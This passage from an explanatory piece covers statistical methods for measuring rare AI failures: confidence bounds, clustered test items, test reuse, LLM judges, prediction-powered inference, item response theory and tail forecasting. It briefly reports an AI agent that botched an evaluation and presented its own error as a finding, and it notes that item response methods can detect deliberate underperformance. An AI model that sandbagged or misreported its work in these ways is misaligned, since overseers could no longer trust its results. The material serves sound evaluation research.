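The company can reduce the amount of testing in two ways. If it already knows the old assistant's failure rate precisely from long use, it needs to test only the new one, on about 2,000 questions. It can also give both assistants the same questions. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, the effects of hard and easy questions then partly cancel, which makes the comparison more precise when the two assistants tend to fail on the same questions.

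Official guidance has begun to recommend this kind of planning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends assessing a benchmark's statistical power and weighing the number of questions against the budget, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

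### Questions that resemble one another

All these numbers assume independent questions. But test writers often start from a template, such as "How much X can I give a child of Y kilograms?", and fill in different drugs and weights. If the assistant mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle others.

Suppose the questions come in families of $m$, and the outcomes of any two questions in a family have correlation $\rho$. Each outcome has its own variance $\sigma^2$ and shares some of it with $m-1$ others, so the variance of a family's average is

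$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size. Families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, and families of 25 have one of 3.4. If the pharmacists' 3,000 questions consist of 120 templates with 25 variants each, they are equivalent to about 880 independent questions. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 dangerous answers a month instead of 1,000. Writing more variants of the same templates helps very little, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective sample size can never exceed $120/0.1 = 1{,}200$.

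Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the bound is only a rough method, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. If every outcome is a success, however, the data contain no information about whether failures cluster, so no model can estimate $\rho$ from them. The evaluator then has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as test results from an earlier version of the assistant that did fail, or assume a pessimistic value.

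Clustering can have a much larger effect in real benchmarks than in these examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors can more than triple when they account for clusters. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase means that the data are only as informative as one-ninth as many independent samples. Repeated answers to one prompt can also be strongly correlated. Anthropic flagged four of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 test, and the model went wrong in about half of its sampled responses to one of the four. Kaur reviewed nine public reports from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine reports gave the information about clustering that a reader needs to interpret a rate.

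With enough failures in the data, an evaluator can model the structure directly. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that evaluation data usually have several levels, with repeated answers to a question, questions within a topic and topics within a field, and that conventional analyses do not track uncertainty across them. In its February 2026 guidance, NIST proposes *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Its researchers fitted them to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. When their assumptions held, the mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider set of questions, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals.

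Mixed models also separate two sources of variation, the differences between questions and the inconsistency of answers to the same question. In NIST's data, language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small data tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 more answers should therefore use more of them for new questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, where repeating questions helps more. Separating the variation is less useful for rare failures, because a test with no failures has no variation to separate.

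### Reusing the test

The formula $(1-p)^n$ also assumes that nobody used the test results to build or choose the system. Suppose a version of the assistant fails once in 1,000 answers. It has a 12.2% chance of answering 2,100 test questions without a failure. If the company runs five such tests and reports only the best one, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 48%. The published result looks the same as one from a single test, but the 0.14% bound that a reader would calculate from it no longer has 95% confidence.

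If the company decides on the number of attempts in advance and reports it, the correction is simple. For $k$ attempts, each must meet a limit of $0.05/k$ instead of 0.05, so the bound after a clean result becomes

$$p_U \approx \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{n}.$$

With ten attempts at 3,000 questions each, the bound on the failure rate is 0.18% instead of 0.1%. The same correction works when ten successive versions of the assistant are given the same secret test, if the developers learn only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Every result they see before then is "fail", so the questions cannot influence what they build next.

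A test set stops giving a valid bound once the developers see which questions the assistant got wrong. In the extreme case, they could add a filter that recognises the 3,000 test questions and returns a safe answer to each. The assistant would then pass every time, but the result would not measure its failure rate on other questions. Ordinary repairs also make the result less informative about other questions, though to a lesser degree, as does training on text that happens to contain the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that they end up in training data. Kaur wants independent bodies to hold the test sets under controlled access.

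In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the *reusable holdout*. Developers may freely study one set of questions, while a program keeps a second set hidden. The program compares each new version's failure rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, it reports only the rate on the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, the version is probably fitted too closely to the open questions, and the program reports the hidden rate with random noise added. It can make only a fixed number of these noisy reports before the developers need a new hidden set.

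This keeps estimates of average performance accurate over a very large number of versions, even when each version depends on earlier reports, but it is poorly suited to rare failures. In the original method, the number of hidden questions grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so an error of 0.1 percentage points takes on the order of a million questions or more. Testing the final version once can support a bound of 0.1% with only 3,000 questions, provided nobody has used them before.

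### Ultra-reliable software and prior evidence

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft control software, which Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered in 1993. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340 years on 1,000 machines. Designers had hoped to get around this by running several independently written programs and combining their outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli replied that the failure rate calculated for such a system depends on the programs failing independently, and that testing can't confirm this at such low rates either.

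Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian methods. They showed that an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate, then sees the program run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By this reasoning, if the medication assistant has given 3,000 clean answers, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean too, and a 0.3% chance that a whole month of a million answers will be.

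But assessors usually know something before the test, such as how the developers built the system, how earlier versions performed and what other analyses found. They can use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with the test results. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the assistant never gives a dangerous dose, and thinks that otherwise it does so once in 1,000 answers. After 3,000 tests with no dangerous dose, the probability that the assistant is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.5%, which is far more reassuring than the bound from the tests alone.

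But this result depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs. If the faulty version would fail only once in 10,000 answers, the same clean test lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to only 7.6%, and the assessor's confidence comes almost entirely from their initial 90% belief that there was no fault. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prior evidence counts, but pointed out that an assessor who is certain of extreme reliability after a modest test must have been nearly certain before it.

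There are grounds for such a belief about some conventional software, because a short program with an exact specification may contain no faults at all. Engineers call this argument "possible perfection". In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that it does not apply to learned models, because their failures are too easy to find and they usually have no complete specification. This objection seems right for language models, but it rules out only a prior belief in perfection, not one based on how similar systems have performed.

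### Driving miles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat each of those rates.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
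|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The figure of 5 billion miles that is also quoted for the 20% improvement comes from the same report, but a test of that length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

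Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that the paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. *Automated Driving System Safety: Miles for 95% Confidence in "Vision Zero"* (2020) makes the more technical objection that RAND's mileage model and others like it use the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy barely affects the figures above, because the 275 million miles come from the exact formula, and a fleet would see more than 90 deaths over either of the longer distances, enough for the approximation to work. It matters when the improvement is large. If driverless cars were 80% safer than people, the bell-curve formula would give only about 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million the exact method requires for a fleet with no deaths.

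Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is close to the shortest of the distances for deaths, 275 million miles. But according to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Crash statistics of this kind count deaths regardless of fault, so his death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the claim that 275 million miles without a death would have supported. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

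The evidence is already strong for less severe crashes, because they are more common and the difference from human drivers is large. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company calculates its confidence intervals with exact methods, including Clopper-Pearson, and adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive.

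A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million driverless miles. But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

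Waymo collected these miles after putting its cars into service, and it pools them across many versions of its software and hardware because dividing them would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. Each new version starts with no miles of its own, so applying the record to it requires assuming that it drives at least as well as its predecessors, which is prior evidence of the kind Littlewood and Strigini discussed. Waymo assesses each new version against a set of acceptance criteria before it carries passengers, rather than basing release decisions on the mileage record.

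## Using a model to grade or predict another model

Every bound on the medication assistant's failure rate requires a count of dangerous answers, so someone has to read the answers. If a pharmacist needs five minutes for each one, 3,000 answers take 250 hours and 20,000 take nearly 1,700. A second language model, the judge, can grade 20,000 in an afternoon. Its verdicts are predictions of the pharmacists' decisions, and some will be wrong.

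*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on using models as graders, explains why older automatic methods work badly for open-ended answers. It is extremely hard to write fixed rules for grading such answers, and traditional automatic scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. "Take no more than 4 grams a day" and "take no more than 40 grams a day" have almost the same wording, but the second limit is ten times the first.

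A judge model can compare two answers or score answers individually. Comparisons reveal finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs. Scores avoid this problem but may shift when the judge model changes. Measuring a failure rate requires individual scores, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be dangerous.

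*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge as a function, $\hat y = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item being judged and $C$ is the context the evaluator supplies. For the assistant, $C$ might include the patient's question, the marking rules and a dosing table. Rewriting the marking rules may change the judge's error rates, so the evaluator has to measure them again.

Human grading can also be hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, describes human evaluation as the best method for open-ended tasks. But it acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. An evaluator can rerun a model judge at any time, as long as the developer keeps the same version available.

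Developers also use judges' verdicts as training rewards and to filter training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge*. This is a reason not to test a system with the judge that helped train it. Training will have removed many of the failures that the judge detects, so those that remain will tend to be ones it misses.

### How a judge's errors change the failure rate

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. Let $F$ be the judge's *false-alarm rate*, the share of good answers it flags as dangerous, and $M$ its *miss rate*, the share of dangerous answers it passes. The judge then flags a share

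$$g = p(1-M) + (1-p)F$$

of all answers. Suppose the assistant fails once in 1,000 answers, and the judge misses 5% of failures and flags 1% of good answers. It will flag about 1.09% of answers, which is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of its flags will be false. When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate swamps them, because nearly all the answers are good.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving for $p$ gives the correction:

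$$p = \frac{g - F}{1 - M - F}.$$

In the example this is $(0.01094 - 0.01)/(0.95 - 0.01)$, or 0.1%, which matches the true failure rate. But the result is very sensitive to errors in $F$. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.9% and the evaluator believes it is 1%, the corrected failure rate is slightly below zero. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, pharmacists would have to check about 38,000 good answers. By the same rough formula, they could measure the assistant's failure rate directly, to the same precision, by reading about 3,800 answers. For rare failures, it is therefore better for pharmacists to read every flagged answer, which removes the false alarms, and a sample of the rest to look for misses.

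*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on informal fixes, such as asking the judge several times or with differently worded instructions. Repetition averages out a judge's inconsistency, but it does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The paper instead includes the judge's error rates in the statistical estimate. One version lets these rates vary between kinds of output, because a judge may catch nearly all overdoses for adults but miss many for infants.

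A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it judges. Suppose two assistants both fail on 3% of answers, and a judge with no false alarms misses 10% of one assistant's failures but 40% of the other's. The measured failure rates will be 2.7% and 1.8%, so the second assistant will appear to fail a third less often. An evaluator who corrects both measured rates using the same miss rate will preserve this false difference.

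### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can avoid estimating the two error rates separately by using the method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of a model's predictions. Suppose the judge alone has graded $N = 20{,}000$ of the assistant's answers, and both the judge and the pharmacists have graded another $n = 500$, drawn at random from the same source. Let $Y$ be 1 if the pharmacists call an answer dangerous and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale.

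The evaluator takes the judge's average on the large set, then takes the average of the pharmacists' label minus the judge's verdict on the small set, and adds the two. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on a related estimation problem, writes the estimator in this form:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

On average, the first term equals $E[f]$ and the second equals $E[Y] - E[f]$, so the judge's bias cancels and $E[Y]$ remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge flips a coin, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

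Because the two sets of answers are separate, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

The first term is small when the judge has graded many answers. The second depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree.

Suppose the pharmacists flag 15 of the 500 answers and the judge flags 20, or 4%. The judge also flags 4% of the large set (800 of 20,000). The correction is $(15-20)/500$, or minus 1 percentage point, so the estimated failure rate is 3%. The precision of this estimate depends on which of the 500 answers the judge flagged.

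If the judge falsely flags ten answers and misses five failures, the difference $Y - f$ is $-1$ for the ten false flags, $+1$ for the five missed failures and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.0299, slightly more than the 0.0291 variance of the pharmacists' labels. If the judge instead makes five false flags and misses no failures, the variance is 0.0099.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
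|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 3% | 0.76 points | 500 |
| With a judge that makes 10 false flags and 5 misses | 3% | 0.79 points | about 470 |
| With a judge that makes 5 false flags and no misses | 3% | 0.47 points | about 1,300 |

The less accurate judge's 20,000 extra verdicts add no precision. With the more accurate judge, the 500 labels give about as much precision as 1,300 labels would alone. Both judges flag 20 answers, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by comparing only the totals.

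When failures are rare, the variance of $Y$ is roughly the assistant's failure rate, and the variance of $Y - f$ is roughly the judge's error rate. The method therefore helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the assistant fails. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 answers, the judge has to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

*PPI++* (2023) relaxes this condition by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight $\lambda$. In the example, the estimate becomes

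$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where the bars are averages over the small and large sets. With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the original one. The method chooses the weight from the data. For the less accurate judge, the best weight is about 0.48, which makes the 500 labels worth about 720. For the better judge it is about 0.73, and the labels are worth about 1,800. The less accurate judge was therefore of some use after all, but the original formula gave its verdicts too much weight. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few disagreements.

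The better judge's result also rests on little evidence. It missed none of 15 failures, but a judge that misses 18% of failures would do as well 5% of the time. And if the judge and the pharmacists had agreed on all 500 answers, the formula would give the correction a variance of zero, the same mistake as reporting an interval from 0% to 0% after a test with no failures. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits failures common enough for the experts to find a fair number of them. It also reproduces the experts' mistakes, because it takes their decisions as the truth.

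### When the judge is no better than the system

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

The reason is easiest to see in the best possible case. Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of answers and the judge gives the wrong verdict on the same share. The judge does the most good if it catches every failure and all its mistakes are false flags. It then flags a share $2p$ of answers, half of them correctly. The unflagged answers contain no failures, so the only remaining uncertainty concerns the flagged ones. Each of these is as uncertain as a coin toss, with a variance of $1/4$, so the average variance over all answers is $2p \times 1/4 = p/2$. Without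 the judge it is $p(1-p)$. Each expert label is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p/2} = 2(1-p)$$

labels, however many answers the judge grades. With a failure rate of 3%, the 500 labels are worth at most 970.

The less accurate judge in the example is exactly at this boundary, since it and the assistant each make 15 mistakes. It saves less than the limit allows because five of its mistakes are misses. The other judge makes only five mistakes, so the limit does not apply to it. In their experiments, Dorner and his co-authors found smaller savings than the theorem allows.

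The theorem matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. But accuracy here means how often the judge's verdicts are right, and a weaker model can still be an accurate judge because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, a judge with a dosing table might grade the assistant reliably even if its own advice would be worse.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator grades answers as pass or fail, that the experts label a random sample, and that their labels are the only source of information about the judge's errors. Relaxing either of the last two assumptions can help a great deal. Suppose the pharmacists choose 85 answers to label from those the less accurate judge flagged and 415 from the rest, and the evaluator weights each group by its true share. Their 500 labels are then worth about 1,040, above the limit of 970. The practical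 gain would be somewhat smaller, because the best split depends on error rates that the evaluator must first estimate.

Outside knowledge of the judge can help even more. If the evaluator knew this judge's false-alarm and miss rates exactly, the judge's 20,000 verdicts alone would be as informative as about 6,300 expert labels. Nobody knows these rates exactly, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* assumes the evaluator knows only limits on them. This is compatible with the theorem, which does not take such limits into account. However, limits measured on older systems may not hold for a new one.

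### Predicting results before the system answers

An *assessor* is a model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a question from the question alone, whereas a judge needs an answer to grade. The assessor learns from that system's results on earlier questions, and often from other systems' results as well. It makes a prediction for each question, unlike the detectors that classify a whole model as faulty or sound.

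*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, is the simplest version. It gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and estimates both from a table showing which systems passed which questions. The probability that a system passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The mixed models that NIST fitted to 22 language models belong to the same family.

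The formula implies that some questions provide little information about a system's ability. For a given $a$, the information is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the system has an even chance of passing the question and less than 0.007 when it has a 99.3% chance. An adaptive test therefore chooses questions whose difficulty is close to the system's estimated ability.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. They also found that three factors explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that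 depends on context. The eight benchmark scores may therefore measure far fewer than eight distinct traits.

Evaluators can also use the fitted curves to check individual models. If a model fails questions that are easy for its apparent ability but passes harder ones, it may be underperforming on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that their method detects simple forms of deliberate underperformance, and also detects when a provider has replaced the model behind an online service.

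Recovering a benchmark score from ten questions relies on the evaluator having already estimated their difficulty from other models' answers. A new question has no such estimate until several systems have answered it. Until then, an assessor has to predict the question's difficulty from its content, and this is less reliable the more the question differs from those the assessor learned from.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They had a language model rate questions on 18 scales for the knowledge and skills they demand, then trained assessors on these ratings. These assessors predicted success well on new questions from familiar benchmarks. They outperformed assessors trained on the question text most on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, though they were still less accurate there than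 on familiar ones.

The company fears rare failures, such as a dangerous dose in answer to an easy question. Item response theory assumes that such failures almost never happen when a system's ability is far above the question's difficulty, and a curve fitted mostly to harder questions cannot show how often they do. An assessor may help pharmacists decide which questions to test first. If the evaluator uses the assessor's predictions to estimate a failure rate, those predictions need the same correction as a judge's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference can provide that correction because it works with predictions from any source.

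### Judging research and other open-ended work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge the quality of research plans. Its benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by a Claude model. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

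Even the experts found the task difficult. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Before any discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals on the same question matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and his co-authors then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs. Keeping only the preferences they reported strong confidence in raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, including pairs of proposals on different questions, brought it to 77%. The benchmark therefore covers the clearest cases, and models would probably score lower on a random selection of proposals.

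The 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and it is the best of 19 results. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which would be strange if its result were pure luck. The 92 pairs also share 50 proposals, so they carry less information than 92 independent pairs would.

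Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to show both orders and average the results, but models with larger swings did worse even after averaging. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct judgments.

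Giving the judge models examples of the researchers' past preferences improved some of them but not others. Their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. An assessor can fail in the same way, by learning patterns in past results that have little to do with why a system succeeds.

Prediction-powered inference gains little from a judge that agrees with experts in only 60% of cases. If each option is right half the time, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.2 with the experts' labels. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best weight on them, an estimate that combines them with 500 expert labels would be about as precise as one from 520 expert labels alone.

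Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (November 2026) that once testers remove a shortcut, newer models score worse than older ones, with the largest drop among OpenAI's models, and scores have ended up below chance. He suggests that the models may simply have a different research philosophy from the researchers. The benchmark cannot rule this out, because it measures agreement with a small group of people rather than whether the preferred projects would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might improve both the labels and the models' verdicts.

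A larger benchmark would at least reduce the sampling error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The reviewers read the full papers, which is an advantage over a ten-minute look at a plan, but their scores are still opinions.

Models acting as judges are also known to tend to favour their own output, so a model that compared its own work with a person's could pick the wrong winner. High benchmark scores do not guarantee sound work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmarks.

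*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an evaluation itself. It set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was testing. An evaluator who checked only whether it had graded the answers correctly would have missed the mistake, because those runs had no answers to grade.

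## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

If the medication assistant gives a dangerous dose once in ten million answers, the 20,000 answers a judge can grade in an afternoon will almost certainly include no dangerous doses. At a million questions a month, the company should still expect one about every ten months. Plain sampling would need impractically many answers to measure a rate this low. Instead, evaluators can measure how close each test question comes to causing a failure and extrapolate, or make failures more frequent by a known factor and correct for it.

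### From pass or fail to a probability

If the assistant answers a question safely once, the evaluator records a pass, but the assistant might still answer the same question with a dangerous dose once in 100 attempts, or once in a billion. This rate is the question's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sending the question many times and counting the failures. If one exact sentence can represent the failure, it is quicker to calculate that sentence's probability without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the language model assigns to each successive token in the sentence.

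In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

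These counts depend heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer is harmless. The judge used here flagged at least one answer to fewer than a fifth of the requests sent to Olmo, so it must wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless answers, at least from Olmo.

### Forecasting the worst question

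*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to predict how bad the worst question will be in a deployment far larger than the test. The method has four steps, where $m$ is the number of test questions and $n$ is the number of deployment questions.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$. The score rises with $p_i$ and has no upper or lower limit, so extrapolating it can never give a probability above 1.
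3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test questions that score at least as high, which is $1/m$ for the highest and $10/m$ for the tenth. Fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. Set the share to $1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

Suppose the company tests 1,000 questions, and the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the highest is 0.01. About one question in 100 then reaches 0.001. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points alone. Between them, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Because the line is straight in the score, $-\ln p$ falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions.

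| Number of questions | $-\ln p$ | Score | Forecast for the worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

No question in the test produces a dangerous dose more than once in 100 attempts, but the forecast for the worst question in a month is about one in four. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the highest probability in the test were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be 0.04, and if the highest probability were 0.02, it would be 0.29. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but all ten lie between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of questions, and the line has to extend well beyond them.

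The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three families of distribution, and the line is straight in the tail for one of them, the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this family by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink predictably with more training, which is a reason to try the method, though only experiments can show whether it works.

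In their main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They counted a failure as a tested model answering with one fixed sentence containing harmful information, and they could compute the probability of that answer directly. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

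The method forecasts the level that one question in $n$ exceeds. Among $n$ questions, at least one exceeds that level about 63% of the time, so even a perfect line would give too low a forecast for the worst question that often. A figure of 34% therefore means that the fitted lines tend to give forecasts that are too high, which is the safer error.

The average error, 1.7 orders of magnitude, is less reassuring. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5, a factor of roughly 3,000. The method gives no margin of error, so an evaluator can't tell whether a particular forecast is within one order of magnitude or much further off. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

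They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling at least 100 answers to each question and counting those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were larger, which left less room for error.

The worst question is only part of the risk. The chance of at least one failure when the assistant answers each of $n$ questions once is

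$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance from 1,000 test questions, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities can require more answers than the test it is meant to replace. Measuring a probability of 0.001 takes several thousand answers to one question, so 1,000 questions could require several million. Stopping early on questions that look safe avoids much of this sampling, since only the ten highest scores matter. The judge's false alarms must also be rarer than the failures, as in any measurement of a low rate.

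### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed for each question. The evaluator draws answers from a second source, the *proposal*, which produces dangerous ones more often, and then gives each answer a weight that undoes the exaggeration. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to a fixed question, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the proposal gives it, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is dangerous and 0 otherwise. Then

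$$p = E_{y \sim \pi}[h(y)] = E_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right],$$

and the estimate from $k$ answers is the average of $h(y)\,\pi(y)/q(y)$. The formula holds only if the proposal has some chance of producing every dangerous answer that the assistant can give.

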